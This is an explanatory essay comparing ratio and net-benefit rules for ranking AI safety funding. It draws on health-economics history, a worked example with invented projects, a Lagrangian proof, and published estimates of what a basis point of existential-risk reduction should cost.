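# Ratio versus Net-Benefit Rules for Ranking AI Safety Interventions

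## Two ways to rank projects

A funder who cannot pay for every project can rank them by the ratio rule or the net-benefit rule. Under the ratio rule, the funder divides each project's benefit by its cost and starts with the highest result. Under the net-benefit rule, the funder takes each project's benefit, subtracts what the same money would have achieved elsewhere, and starts with the largest remainder. Economists who appraise public works and medicines have used versions of both rules for decades and developed most of the theory.

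AI safety interventions are projects that aim to lower the chance that advanced AI systems cause grave harm through accident, misuse or a loss of human control. Some are technical research on how to train systems that reliably do what their developers intend, or how to notice when they don't. Evaluations groups test models for dangerous abilities, such as helping someone build a biological weapon. Policy groups draft laws and standards and try to get governments to adopt them. Fellowships train people to do any of this work, so their effects come later, through the careers of the people they train.

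The budgets of these projects now vary enormously. A student programme can run on a few hundred thousand dollars, while the largest grant in *We’re Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (2026), the philanthropic funder Coefficient Giving's account of its own giving, was $160 million. Because of this, the two rules can put the same project at opposite ends of the list.

### Benefit and its units

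Ranking projects requires expressing what they achieve in one common unit. Health economists use the quality-adjusted life year, or QALY. NICE, the National Institute for Health and Care Excellence, which advises England's health service on which treatments to pay for, describes it as combining the length of life that a treatment adds with its effect on quality of life. A year in full health counts as 1 QALY, and four extra years at a quality of 0.5 count as 2. The quality figure comes from a short questionnaire that patients fill in about mobility, self-care, usual activities, pain and anxiety. Weights from a survey of the general public turn their answers into a single number.

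AI safety has several candidate units, none as settled. The most direct is the basis point of risk, a reduction of 0.01 percentage points in the probability of an existential catastrophe (one that kills humanity or permanently ruins its prospects). A project that took this probability from 10% to 9.99% would be worth one basis point. Another unit is the year of research work, weighted by the researcher's ability and the relevance of the topic. This is much easier to estimate, because a funder can at least find out how many people from a fellowship went on to do research. But it leaves out work outside research, so a policy group scores close to zero whatever laws it helps to pass. To compare the policy group with a fellowship, a funder has to convert both into something closer to the final outcome, and the conversion is mostly guesswork.

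No one can measure the benefit directly in any of these units. An existential catastrophe happens at most once, so there is no frequency to observe. A one-basis-point reduction in risk means one fewer catastrophe in ten thousand reruns of history. A project's benefit is also the difference between the world with it and the world without it, and only one of those worlds exists. A drug trial gets around this problem with a control group, which a campaign for a law doesn't have.

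The length of the causal chain also makes benefits hard to estimate. Suppose a research team invents a way to detect deception in AI systems. The method averts a catastrophe only if developers adopt it, the system in question would have deceived them, and no other safeguard would have caught the problem. Each of these chances is a judgement. Someone who puts them at 10%, 5% and 20% gets 0.1 × 0.05 × 0.2 = 0.001, or one in a thousand, while someone who doubles each of them gets an answer eight times as large.

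### The terms and their arithmetic

This example compares four invented projects, with their benefits measured in points. A fellowship costs $10M and yields 10 points, an evaluations group costs $40M and yields 32, a policy group costs $30M and yields 21, and an alignment institute (a large centre for research on making AI systems act as intended) costs $160M and yields 104. The fallback is open-ended research grants, which yield 0.4 points per $1M however much is spent on them. The costs are realistic in size, but the points are not estimates for any real organisation.

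The evaluations group can serve to define the terms.

- Benefit is what a project achieves compared with a world in which it does not go ahead. If the total would be 132 points with the group and 100 without it, the benefit is 132 − 100 = 32 points.
- Cost is the money that the project takes out of the funder's budget. With $25M for staff and $15M for computing, that is 25 + 15 = $40M.
- The budget is everything the funder has to spend. The four projects together cost 10 + 40 + 30 + 160 = $240M, so a funder with $100M has to leave something out.
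- The ratio is benefit divided by cost: 32 ÷ 40 = 0.8 points per $1M.
- The funding bar is the benefit per dollar that a project must beat, because the money could earn that much elsewhere. "Elsewhere" in this example means the open-ended grants, where the group's $40M would bring 40 × 0.4 = 16 points.
- Net benefit is benefit minus the bar times the cost: 32 − 16 = 16 points.

The same sums for all the projects give two different lists.

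| Project | Cost ($M) | Benefit (points) | Ratio (points per $1M) | Place by ratio | Net benefit at a bar of 0.4 (points) | Place by net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 10 | 10 | 1.0 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| Evaluations group | 40 | 32 | 0.8 | 2 | 16 | 2 |
| Policy group | 30 | 21 | 0.7 | 3 | 9 | 3 |
| Alignment institute | 160 | 104 | 0.65 | 4 | 40 | 1 |
| Open-ended grants | any sum | 0.4 per $1M | 0.4 | – | 0 | – |

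The fellowship and the institute swap places between the two lists because the ratio doesn't depend on a project's size, while net benefit equals cost × (ratio − bar). The fellowship's ratio exceeds the bar by 0.6 points per million dollars, and it costs $10 million, so its net benefit is 10 × 0.6 = 6 points. The institute's ratio exceeds the bar by only 0.25, but it costs $160 million, so its net benefit is 160 × 0.25 = 40 points. The evaluations group ranks above the policy group on both lists because it is larger and better per dollar.

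Net benefit can also be expressed in dollars, which some people find easier to picture. Dividing the institute's 40 points by the bar gives 40 ÷ 0.4 = $100M. The funder would have to spend $260M on open-ended grants to get the institute's 104 points, which is $100M more than the institute costs. Dividing every project's net benefit by the same bar doesn't change their order.

Unlike the order by ratio, the order by net benefit depends on the bar, so anyone who ranks by net benefit needs to set one. If the bar rises to 0.6, the institute loses its lead, falling to 104 − 96 = 8 points, level with the evaluations group at 32 − 24 = 8, and the fellowship (4) moves ahead of the policy group (3).

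The literature uses other names for these quantities and sometimes inverts them. Health economists usually state the ratio as cost per unit of benefit, so that lower is better. On that convention, the evaluations group costs $1.25M per point, and the bar of 0.4 becomes a "threshold" of $2.5M per point. YHEC's *Net health benefit* (2016), a glossary entry from a health economics consultancy in York, gives the formula as QALYs gained − cost ÷ threshold. For the evaluations group that is 32 − 40 ÷ 2.5 = 16, as before. The companion entry, YHEC's *Net monetary benefit* (2016), gives the version in money as benefit × threshold − cost, which for the same group is 32 × 2.5 − 40 = $40M.

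When public projects are appraised, the corresponding measures are the benefit-cost ratio and the net present value, which is benefits minus costs with both in money. Net present value can be mistaken for net benefit, but plain subtraction charges a project one dollar for each dollar it uses, even when the budget is so tight that the dollar would have done far more good elsewhere. For this reason, Pannell Discussions' *NPV versus BCR part 1*, a post on an economics blog, advises funders with a limited budget and unrelated projects to rank by ratio, and warns that ranking by net present value can give much worse results. A reader replied that subtraction should work if each budget dollar carries the right charge for its scarcity. The funding bar is such a charge, so the warning applies to subtraction without a bar or with the wrong one.

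### Health technology assessment

Health technology assessment is how public health systems work out what a treatment is worth before deciding whether to pay for it. The internationally agreed definition of "technology" includes vaccines, tests, devices, procedures and whole programmes as well as drugs (O'Rourke, Oortwijn and Schuller, 2020, *The new definition of health technology assessment*). The field began with a question about evidence, and ranking came later. In 1975 Senators Edward Kennedy and Jacob Javits asked the Office of Technology Assessment, a research office of the US Congress, whether "a reasonable amount of justification" should come before costly new medical technologies went into general use (Banta and Behney, 2009, *Office of Technology Assessment health program*). The office published its first report on the subject the next year. The practice spread abroad from the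 late 1980s, and several countries began using it to decide what health insurance covers (Banta and Jonsson, 2009, *History of HTA*).

An assessment can correctly show that something is worth buying without showing that it is the best thing to buy next. An early example is the office's 1979 study of the vaccine against pneumococcal disease, which found that the vaccine was good value. Medicare, the federal insurance programme for older Americans, did not cover it. A manufacturer took the report to every congressional office, and Congress changed the law to add it. At least one observer then complained that the result was perverse, because Medicare still did not cover the influenza vaccine, which was more effective and more important. Banta and Behney, who worked at the office, say the staff agreed. The staff went on to analyse the influenza vaccine too, and Congress eventually added it.

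Ranking requires comparing all the options. *Cost–effectiveness analysis* (2016), a textbook chapter, describes the aim as choosing the combination of programmes that produces the most health from a given level of resources. One way to do this is the ratio rule, which lists every programme in a "league table" by cost per QALY, cheapest first, and funds them in order until the money runs out. Hardly any health system knows the cost per QALY of everything it does, so most agencies compare each new treatment with a threshold instead. NICE now uses a range of £25,000 to £35,000 per QALY. It recommends around 70 treatments a year, 91% of those it evaluates, and expects the government's recent increase in the threshold to add three to five more.

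Net benefit came later, in Stinnett and Mullahy's *Net Health Benefits* (1998). They proposed it because the usual statistical methods for describing uncertainty break down for ratios in many situations. Ratios remained the standard way for agencies to report results, although Paulden argues in *Calculating and Interpreting ICERs and Net Benefit* (2020) that agencies do not need them.

### Integer programming

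Integer programming is the branch of mathematics that looks for the best plan when some of the quantities in it must be whole numbers. It grew out of linear programming, which finds the best plan under a set of limits but allows fractional answers. In 1957 Ralph Gomory, then a young mathematician at Princeton and a Navy consultant, attended a Navy presentation of a linear programming model of a naval task force. One of the presenters remarked that whole-number answers would be nice, since 1.3 aircraft carriers was not directly usable. Gomory (2010), in his introduction to *Outline of an Algorithm for Integer Solutions to Linear Programs*, says that he spent about a week getting nowhere. Then he noticed that if the best fractional plan scores 7.14, and every whole-number plan must have a whole-number score, no whole-number plan can score more than 7. One can add that as a new limit, solve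 again, and repeat until the answer is in whole numbers. George Dantzig had already added limits of this kind by hand for one famous problem, finding the shortest round trip through a set of cities. Gomory's method produced them systematically, and he proved that it always finishes.

A grant-maker meets the aircraft-carrier problem when a project is useless unless fully funded. The plan must then assign each project 1 (fund it) or 0 (don't), and the task is to find the most valuable set that fits the budget. This is called the knapsack problem. The four invented projects allow only 2 × 2 × 2 × 2 = 16 combinations, few enough to check by hand, but thirty projects allow more than a billion. In *Mathematical programming for the optimal allocation of health care resources*, Epstein, Chalabi and colleagues (2005) checked every combination for a small set of treatments for which each group of patients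 had to get the same care. They note that this works only when there are very few yes-or-no choices.

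## When the two rules pick the same projects

At a bar of 0.4, the alignment institute comes first of the four invented projects by net benefit and last by ratio. But what a funder finally needs is a decision about which projects to pay for, and on that the two rules agree if five conditions hold:

- The funder has one fixed budget, and nothing except money limits the choice.
- Projects are divisible, meaning that the funder can buy any fraction of each one.
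- Returns are constant: half of a project's cost buys half of its benefit.
- Projects are independent. Paying for one doesn't change the cost or benefit of another, and the funder can combine them in any way.
- The funder knows every cost and benefit in advance.

Under these conditions, funding projects in order of ratio until the money runs out gives the largest total benefit the budget can buy. Funding every project with a positive net benefit gives the same total if the bar equals the shadow price and any money left over goes to a project whose net benefit is exactly zero. The shadow price is the extra benefit that one more dollar of budget would bring if the funder spent all the money as well as possible.

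Some real spending comes close to these conditions. Sendi (2005), in *Decision rules and uncertainty in the economic evaluation of health care technologies*, suggests that returns may be constant for treatments that consist only of prescription drugs, if the price of the drug doesn't depend on how many patients take it. In radiotherapy, by contrast, the cost per patient falls as the number of patients grows, because a hospital has to buy expensive machines before it can treat anyone.

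### Spending $200M

A funder with $200M pays for the fellowship, the evaluations group and the policy group in full, which takes 10 + 40 + 30 = $80M. The remaining $120M covers 120 ÷ 160 = 75% of the institute and yields 0.75 × 104 = 78 points. The total is 10 + 32 + 21 + 78 = 141 points. An extra $1M would go to the institute and add 0.65 points, so the shadow price is 0.65 points per $1M. The net-benefit rule leads to the same spending when it uses this price.

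| Project | Cost ($M) | Benefit (points) | Bar × cost (points) | Net benefit at a bar of 0.65 (points) | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fellowship | 10 | 10 | 6.5 | 3.5 | Fund |
| Evaluations group | 40 | 32 | 26 | 6 | Fund |
| Policy group | 30 | 21 | 19.5 | 1.5 | Fund |
| Alignment institute | 160 | 104 | 104 | 0 | Fund with what is left |
| Open-ended grants | any sum | 0.4 per $1M | 0.65 per $1M | −0.25 per $1M | Don't fund |

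The two rules still rank the projects differently, with the evaluations group first by net benefit and the fellowship first by ratio. The order no longer affects which projects get funded, because the funder pays for everything above the bar. Each dollar spent on the institute has a return exactly at the bar, so net benefit doesn't determine how much funding it should get. The amount depends on the remaining budget, which is $120M.

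The two rules' agreement depends on setting the right bar. At 0.4, all four projects have a positive net benefit, but together they cost $40M more than the funder has. A funder who worked down the list by net benefit would fund the institute for $160M and the evaluations group for $40M, getting 104 + 32 = 136 points instead of 141. A bar of 0.4 fits only a budget of $240M or more, which covers all four projects and leaves any further money for open-ended grants.

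The shadow price falls in steps as the budget grows. In this example it is 1.0 for a budget below $10M, 0.8 from $10M to $50M, 0.7 from $50M to $80M, 0.65 from $80M to $240M and 0.4 above that. Epstein and colleagues found the same pattern when they calculated the best use of various budgets for three groups of treatments that NICE had appraised: flu drugs, a lymphoma drug and a long-acting insulin. They point out that with a single budget, at most one programme is ever part-way between two treatments. Extra money spent on that programme brings a constant return until the programme is complete, and then the return drops. In their example the shadow price reached zero at £338M, when every group of patients already had the most effective treatment.

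### Proof

The ratio rule follows from an exchange argument. Suppose a spending plan puts money into one project while a project with a higher ratio still has room for more. Moving $1M from the lower-ratio project to the higher one keeps the total cost the same and raises the total benefit by the difference between the ratios. Repeating such moves, and spending any idle money, turns any plan into the plan that fills projects in order of ratio. Each step raises the total benefit, so no other plan can beat that one, although a plan that differs only in how it divides money between projects with equal ratios can match it.

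In the 136-point plan, moving $10M from the institute to the fellowship gains 10 × (1.0 − 0.65) = 3.5 points. Moving another $30M from the institute to the policy group gains 30 × (0.7 − 0.65) = 1.5 points, which brings the total to 141. Each move relies on the conditions. In the first, divisibility lets the funder take $10M out of the institute, constant returns mean that the institute loses exactly 6.5 points, and independence means that the evaluations group's 32 points don't change.

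The link to net benefit comes from the Lagrangian, a standard tool for finding the best plan under a limit. It replaces the limit with a price on the scarce resource. Let project *i* have benefit bᵢ and cost cᵢ, let xᵢ be the fraction of it that the funder buys, and let B be the budget. The problem is to

maximise Σ xᵢbᵢ, subject to Σ xᵢcᵢ ≤ B and 0 ≤ xᵢ ≤ 1.

The Lagrangian adds the unspent budget to the objective, valued at a price of λ points per dollar:

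L = Σ xᵢbᵢ + λ(B − Σ xᵢcᵢ) = λB + Σ xᵢ(bᵢ − λcᵢ).

The term λB is the same for every plan, and bᵢ − λcᵢ is the net benefit of project *i* at a bar of λ. The funder can therefore maximize L by deciding on each project separately, setting xᵢ to 1 where net benefit is positive, to 0 where it is negative, and to any fraction where it is zero. A project's net benefit is positive exactly when its ratio, bᵢ ÷ cᵢ, exceeds λ.

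The last step is to show that the plan with the largest L also has the largest benefit the budget allows. If we set λ to the ratio of the project at which the money runs out, and fund just enough of that project to spend exactly B, the unspent budget is zero, so the plan's L equals its benefit. Any other plan within the budget has zero or more left unspent, so its benefit is at most its own L, which is at most the largest L. The largest L is the first plan's benefit, so no other plan within the budget has a larger benefit.

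With a budget of $200M and λ = 0.65, λB is 130 points and the net benefits add up to 3.5 + 6 + 1.5 + 0 = 11, so the ceiling is 141 points. Another $1M of budget raises λB by 0.65 points and leaves the net benefits unchanged, which is why λ is the shadow price. The ceiling also applies to projects that can't be divided, because ruling out fractions only removes some of the plans, though the funder may then have no plan that reaches it.

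### How the two rules developed

Buying in order of ratio predates its use in medicine. *Discrete-Variable Extremum Problems* (Dantzig, 1957) is usually credited with using this method to solve the version of the knapsack problem in which the packer may take a fraction of an item. The packer adds items in descending order of value per unit of weight and takes only as much of the last one as fits.

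Weinstein and Zeckhauser (1973) showed how widely the idea applies in *Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation*. In one of their problems, a government agency has 70 units of a scarce resource and five possible projects. Two projects, with ratios of 4.0 and 2.5, use 50 units. The other 20 units cover two thirds of a project with a ratio of 2.0, which makes 2.0 the "critical ratio". They assumed that every project was divisible and had constant returns, to set aside the problem of indivisible projects.

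They showed that the same mathematics solves a classic problem in statistics. A statistician has to decide which results of an experiment to count as evidence for a hypothesis. Counting a result raises the chance of recognising the hypothesis when it is true, but also the chance of a false alarm when it isn't. The permitted rate of false alarms is the budget, and the statistician counts results in order of the ratio of the first increase to the second, starting with the highest.

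"Critical Ratios and Efficient Allocation" (Weinstein and Zeckhauser, 1973) contributes to the choice between rules mainly by giving the critical ratio three meanings. It is the cutoff on the list of ratios, the shadow price of the resource, and the weight to put on the resource in a problem that has no budget limit but the same solution. In that problem, the agency maximises the benefit of its projects plus the critical ratio times whatever resource it doesn't use. This is the net-benefit rule with a constant added, and it appeared 25 years before Stinnett and Mullahy's paper on the rule.

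League tables provided numbers for applying the theory. Fox-Rushby, Mills and Walker, in *Setting health priorities*, trace the first one in Britain to a 1985 paper on heart bypass surgery by the economist Alan Williams. A conference had recommended a large increase in these operations. Williams compared their cost per QALY with that of unrelated treatments and found bypasses much more cost-effective than heart transplants but less so than hip replacements. He judged that only the most severe cases had a fairly strong claim on extra money, and described his data as crude.

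Later tables were longer but no more reliable. In 1993 Mason, Drummond and Torrance, in *Some guidelines on the use of cost effectiveness league tables*, traced the sources of a British table with 21 entries. It ran from £220 per QALY for cholesterol tests and diet advice to £126,290 for an anaemia drug given to dialysis patients, assuming the drug didn't prolong life. Twenty of the figures came from six studies, and the researchers couldn't trace the other one. Some studies compared a treatment with doing nothing, some compared it with minimal care, and some measured the effect of extending a service to more patients, so a treatment's place in the table depended partly on which comparison its study used. Mason and colleagues still thought decision makers would probably do worse by comparing treatments informally.

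Finding the shadow price requires knowing where the budget runs out, which depends on each project's total cost as well as its ratio. Someone who knows only that the four AI safety projects yield 1.0, 0.8, 0.7 and 0.65 points per million dollars can't tell which of them $200M will cover, even if those ratios are accurate.

In 1992 the health economists Stephen Birch and Amiram Gafni argued that cost-effectiveness decision rules failed to maximise health, partly because real programmes are indivisible. Magnus Johannesson and Milton Weinstein replied in 1993 with *On the decision rules of cost-effectiveness analysis*, which became a standard statement of the rules. They agreed that the point about indivisibility was valid but said it was well known, and they attributed most of the other objections to misuse of the ratios. In particular, they distinguished independent programmes, which a health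 system can combine freely, from alternative treatments for the same patients, of which it can choose only one.

As Epstein and colleagues explain, Johannesson and Weinstein showed that funding everything that passes a threshold is equivalent to solving the budget problem, if one accepts the total cost as the budget. In the AI safety example, a threshold of 0.75 admits the fellowship and the evaluations group, so it implies a budget of $50M. McKenna, Chalabi and colleagues (2008), in *Budgetary Policies and Available Actions*, describe two ways a health system could work. A higher authority can decide what health is worth and let spending follow, or it can fix the budget and let the threshold follow. If it sets both and they don't match, the threshold no longer reflects what the money could achieve elsewhere.

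Researchers supported net benefit before it had a settled name. *Cost-Effectiveness* (1988), an article in a journal for evaluators of health programmes, argues that comparing net benefits can show which of several competing strategies is the most cost-effective, while comparing ratios can't. Stinnett and Mullahy's *Net Health Benefits* added a statistical use for it, at a time when researchers increasingly had cost and health data on individual patients. Suppose a new drug costs £1,000 more than the old one and has almost the same effect on health. If it adds 0.001 QALYs, the ratio is £1,000,000 per QALY, and if it removes 0.001 QALYs, the ratio is −£1,000,000. At a threshold of £25,000, the £1,000 is worth 0.04 QALYs, so the net health benefit moves only from −0.039 to −0.041, a change smooth enough for ordinary statistical methods to handle.

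Sendi points out that this convenience has a drawback, because net benefit doesn't show the return on the money spent. At a threshold of $100,000 per QALY, a large programme that costs $90,000 and yields 1 QALY has a net benefit of $10,000. So does a small programme that costs $10,000 and yields 0.2 QALYs, although its QALYs cost only $50,000 each. The two programmes no longer tie when the threshold matches the budget. With $90,000 to spend, the best plan is to fund the small programme and eight ninths of the large one, so the right threshold is $90,000 per QALY. At that threshold, the small programme's net benefit is 0.2 × 90,000 − 10,000 = $8,000, and the large one's is zero.

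A year after Stinnett and Mullahy's paper, Laska, Meisner and colleagues (1999) formally proved in *Ratio‐based and net benefit‐based approaches to health care resource allocation* that the rules are equivalent, both under a fixed budget and under a fixed price for health. They concluded that people should choose between the rules on other grounds, such as how well each one handles uncertainty.

The theorem is sound, but very few diseases are treated the way its optimal plan prescribes. Hay (2015), in *Cost Effectiveness Analysis With and Without Stochastic Uncertainty*, notes that the plan gives every disease one treatment or none, except for a single disease at the margin that may get two. Hay's main explanation for the difference is that no planner fully trusts the estimates.

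AI safety projects break the conditions in more ways:

- Funders have no complete list of projects from which to calculate the shadow price, so they have to estimate the bar.
- Some projects do harm as well as good, or change costs outside the funder's budget.
- Three quarters of a research institute may achieve far less than three quarters of its benefit.
- Many projects come in several sizes with diminishing returns, and the funder can choose only one size.
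- A single large project can use so much money that it changes what the rest could earn.
- The benefits are uncertain, often by a factor of ten or more.
- Skilled people, computing power and the funder's own time can run out before the money does.

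## The funding bar

To use the net-benefit rule, AI safety funders have to estimate a bar. Published estimates of what a basis point of risk reduction should cost range from about $5 million to more than $70 billion. Much of that spread exists because people use one term for two different quantities.

### Worth and opportunity cost

A funder can set the bar by the worth of a basis point, which is how much a person or a society should be willing to give up for it, and turn down projects that cost more than their results are worth. Another option is to set the bar by opportunity cost and turn down projects that achieve less than the same money would achieve elsewhere.

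Sempere (2026) explains the difference with an example about headphones in *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions*. Sempere once estimated that good headphones were worth $6,000 to $100,000 in better mental health and extra productivity, and would have paid $6,000 if there had been no other way to get them. But excellent headphones cost less than $500, so anyone who pays $6,000 because the headphones are worth it loses more than $5,500 that could have bought something else.

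A funder with a limited budget is in the same position. Suppose the funder in the invented example decides that a point is worth $10M, which sets the bar at 0.1 points per $1M. Every project clears this bar, and so do the open-ended grants, so it excludes nothing. Ranking the projects by net benefit at this bar is also a poor guide. The institute comes first, with a net benefit of 104 − 16 = 88 points. If the budget is $80M and projects are divisible, a funder who starts at the top of the list buys half the institute and gets 52 points. The other three projects cost exactly $80M together and yield 10 + 32 + 21 = 63 points. With a bar between 0.65 and 0.7 points per $1M, the funder would have chosen those three and excluded the institute. The funder may be right that a point is worth $10M, but the money could have bought points for much less.

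What a reduction in risk is worth matters more when the spender can choose the size of its budget. A government can raise taxes or borrow, so it can keep buying reductions in risk until the next one costs as much as it is worth. McKenna and colleagues described this arrangement, in which an authority decides what health is worth and sets spending accordingly. A foundation with a fixed endowment can't expand its budget this way.

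Opportunity cost also depends on which alternatives the donor is considering. Sempere points out that a donor deciding between global health and existential risk should compare the cost of a basis point of risk reduction with the cost of saving lives through health charities, about $5,000 per life. Once the donor has decided to work on existential risk, the relevant comparison is with the cheapest basis points available, which may cost far less.

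### How the order changes with the bar

Choosing the institute over the fellowship costs an extra $160M − $10M = $150M and brings an extra 104 − 10 = 94 points. The two have the same net benefit, about 3.7 points, when the bar is 94 ÷ 150, or about 0.63 points per $1M. Below that bar, the extra $150M does more good in the institute than elsewhere, while above it the funder does more good by funding the fellowship and spending the $150M elsewhere. Any two projects with different costs tie when the bar equals the difference in their benefits divided by the difference in their costs.

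Each pair of projects has its own tie point, so the list rearranges itself in several steps as the bar rises.

| Bar (points per $1M) | Fellowship | Evaluations group | Policy group | Alignment institute | First by net benefit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 32 | 21 | 104 | Institute |
| 0.2 | 8 | 24 | 15 | 72 | Institute |
| 0.5 | 5 | 12 | 6 | 24 | Institute |
| 0.7 | 3 | 4 | 0 | −8 | Evaluations group |
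| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2 | −1.5 | −16 | Fellowship |

At a funding bar of 0.75, the order by net benefit happens to match the order by ratio. At a bar of zero, cost drops out of the formula, so the ranking depends only on the size of each project's benefit.

Some valuations of the future can unintentionally put the funding bar very close to zero. Longtermists hold that improving the long-run future is a moral priority, largely because so many people could live in it. Suppose that 100 trillion people will live if humanity avoids an existential catastrophe, and that a funder values each life at $5,000. Removing one basis point of existential risk is then worth 100 trillion × 0.0001 × $5,000 = $50 trillion, so $10 billion is equivalent to 0.0002 basis points. A project that removes 1.01 basis points for $10 billion has a net benefit of 1.01 − 0.0002 = 1.0098 basis points. It beats a project that removes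 1 basis point for $10 million, even though the extra 0.01 basis points cost $9.99 billion.

This happens only if the funder sets the bar by what a project is worth. For someone choosing among ways to reduce existential risk, a larger future multiplies the value of every project, and of whatever else the money could do, by the same factor, so the ranking stays the same.

Shulman and Thornley, in *How Much Should Governments Pay to Prevent Catastrophes?*, describe what a government might do if it considered the loss of future generations overwhelmingly bad. It might pay researchers large salaries not to develop slightly risky technologies, or build self-sufficient underground colonies whose residents never leave. It would have to raise taxes and cut pensions and medical care to pay for this. They argue that no democratic government could sustain such a policy, because most citizens care only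 to a limited extent about whether future generations exist.

They also advise longtermists against counting future generations in a project's benefits and then applying a threshold from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. They object that public spending would rise to a level most citizens would reject. The method is also inconsistent, because a health service's threshold counts the life-years of its patients but not those of their descendants. If it counted both, the treatments the service already funds would also appear to produce far more benefit, and the threshold would be much harder to meet.

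### Dollars per basis point

Sempere tried to narrow the range by working out the least and the most that a funder should pay for one basis point. SoGive, which advises donors, commissioned the work, and Sempere wrote it several years before posting it in July 2026, so its dollar figures are old. A lower price is a stricter test. At $5.4 million per basis point, a project must remove 0.19 basis points for every $1 million.

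The floor assumes that it would be a good outcome if funders concerned with existential risk spent all their money and eliminated the risk, so they should be willing to pay at least the average price this implies. Sempere put their funds at $3 billion to $15 billion and the risk at 7% to 30% over roughly the next century. With $9 billion and 18%, or 1,800 basis points, the price is $5 million per basis point. The full calculation draws from both ranges and gives a mean of $5.4 million and a median of $4.2 million. The floor rises in proportion to the money available and falls as the estimated risk rises, so it needs updating whenever a large new funder appears.

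The ceiling comes from imagining the largest effort humanity could make against a threat like misaligned AI. Sempere pictures a "mega Manhattan project" that employs 10 to 100 million people for 5 to 50 years, at $20,000 to $200,000 a year each, and brings the risk from 100% to zero. The geometric means of these ranges are about 32 million people, 16 years and $63,000, which gives a total of roughly $32 trillion, or about $3 billion for each of the 10,000 basis points of risk removed. The median of Sempere's simulation is also about $3 billion, and the mean is $6.6 billion. Sempere concedes that a limit on what all of humanity could spend doesn't strictly bind a small donor. It still serves as a warning, because a project that costs more than this per basis point couldn't solve the problem even if the whole world paid for it.

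The ceiling is more than 500 times the floor, so Sempere added a benchmark between them. GiveWell, which evaluates charities, compares candidates with simple cash transfers to poor people, and Sempere wanted an equivalent that could absorb money at a fairly steady return. Another funder's grants wouldn't do. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes many small grants in this field, has steeply diminishing returns, and the value of its grants varies a great deal from year to year. Sempere chose technical AI safety research by talented new researchers, as in the training programme MATS, and estimated its price from the record of the whole field:

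- The AI safety community has reduced existential risk by 0.01% to 2%.
- It consists of 300 to 10,000 people.
- Each costs $70,000 to $150,000 a year.
- They have worked for 3 to 7 years on average.

The result ranges from $1.8 million to $1.25 billion per basis point, with a median of $27 million. The mean is $94 billion, probably because the community achieves almost nothing in some runs of the simulation, which makes the cost per basis point enormous. The mean of the inverse, 0.136 basis points per $1 million (or one per $7.4 million), is more useful for setting a bar because it is the average reduction in risk that a funder gives up by diverting $1 million from this research. SoGive's editors suspected that the community was smaller than Sempere assumed, had worked for less time and had reduced risk by more, all of which would lower the cost per basis point. They also suspected that each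 person cost more, which would raise it.

Even the gap between the floor and the middle benchmark can change a decision. Suppose one invented point equals a tenth of a basis point. The fellowship then removes 1 basis point for $10 million, and the institute removes 10.4 for $160 million. Their net benefits are equal when the bar is $150 million ÷ 9.4, or about $16 million per basis point. At the floor of $5.4 million, neither is worth funding. At the middle benchmark of $27 million, both are, and the institute has the larger net benefit, 4.5 basis points compared with 0.6.

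Sempere also lists earlier estimates. Several are answers to a question on the Effective Altruism Forum about how many 2021 dollars people would trade off against a 0.01% chance of existential catastrophe. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good.

| Estimate | Date | Price per basis point | Method | Type of bar |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sempere's floor | Years before 2026 | $5.4M | All available funds divided by all the risk | Opportunity cost, lower limit |
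| Sempere's research benchmark | Years before 2026 | $27M (median) | Cost of the AI safety community divided by its effect | Opportunity cost |
| Linch, forum user | 2021 | $100M to $1B | Gut feeling about the grants on offer | Opportunity cost |
| Sempere's ceiling | Years before 2026 | $3B (median) | Largest project humanity could mount | Opportunity cost, upper limit |
| Khorton, forum user | 2021 | $3.5B | People now alive, at the price of saving a life through health charities | Opportunity cost in global health |
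| Ajeya Cotra, Open Philanthropy | By 2021 | $20B | $200 trillion per world saved | Opportunity cost in global health |
| Sempere's earlier answer | 2021 | $70B or more | As Khorton, plus future generations discounted by 5% a year | Opportunity cost in global health |

Cotra's employer, Open Philanthropy, is now called Coefficient Giving. Sempere reads its $20 billion as the price at which reducing existential risk still beats global health work, and notes that a funder could accept that price in this comparison while still expecting to find basis points for far less. The $20 billion and Linch's $100 million can therefore both be reasonable. Thomas Kwa's later estimates, in an unpublished document, work backwards from Linch's figure, so they don't independently support it.

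Another entry on Sempere's list contains an error. The research organisation Rethink Priorities described a project that reduces risk by 0.6% for $8 billion to $20 billion, which Sempere converts to $1.6 million to $4 million per basis point. But 0.6% is 60 basis points, so the cost is $133 million to $333 million per basis point, which falls inside Linch's range. Rethink Priorities offered the project as an example, not a threshold.

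AI safety funders currently base their funding bars on their own track records and budgets. The chapter on how funders choose describes these bars.

### What a government should pay

Governments usually set the bar by how much people value the benefit. American agencies estimate how much people would pay for a small reduction in their chance of dying, and scale it up to the "value of a statistical life". If people would each pay $1,000 to avoid a 1-in-10,000 chance of death, 10,000 of them would together pay $10 million to prevent one expected death.

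Shulman and Thornley applied this method to a package of American measures against pandemics, nuclear war and AI disasters. They chose cautious inputs to see whether the package would still pass:

1. It costs $400 billion over ten years. AI safety and governance account for at most $10 billion of that.
2. It lowers the chance of a catastrophe that kills at least 5 billion people by 0.1 percentage points.
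3. Such a catastrophe would kill at least five ninths of Americans, so the package saves about 181,500 American lives in expectation.
4. At $7 million each, the lowest value that the Department of Transportation uses, those lives are worth $1.27 trillion.
5. If the benefit arrives only after ten years, discounting it at 7% a year leaves $646 billion.

The benefit-cost ratio is 646 ÷ 400 = 1.6. Shulman and Thornley think a reduction of 0.5 percentage points is more realistic, which raises the ratio above 5. If the calculation also uses the department's main value of $11.8 million per life and a 3% discount rate, the ratio exceeds 20. Even in the cautious version, about 80% of the benefit goes to Americans who are already alive.

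The cautious version is sensitive to the bar. At $100,000 per QALY instead, the benefit is $412 billion, which barely covers the cost. At $50,000, a figure American researchers often cite, the benefit would be half that and the package as a whole would fail. Shulman and Thornley respond that the $50,000 figure has no principled basis and has not kept up with inflation or incomes since the mid-1990s, and that many of the individual measures would pass anyway.

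The result also depends on whose lives the calculation includes. On these cautious inputs, a measure that cost $1 trillion for the same 0.1 points would be too expensive for the United States alone, but worthwhile for a group of countries that shared the cost.

The package costs $40 billion per basis point on the cautious estimate and $8 billion on the more realistic one, both above Sempere's $3 billion ceiling. A government that compares the package with what its citizens would otherwise buy for themselves can reasonably pay for it, but a foundation that can buy a basis point for $100 million elsewhere should not. The cheapest measures in the package may be worth funding for both.

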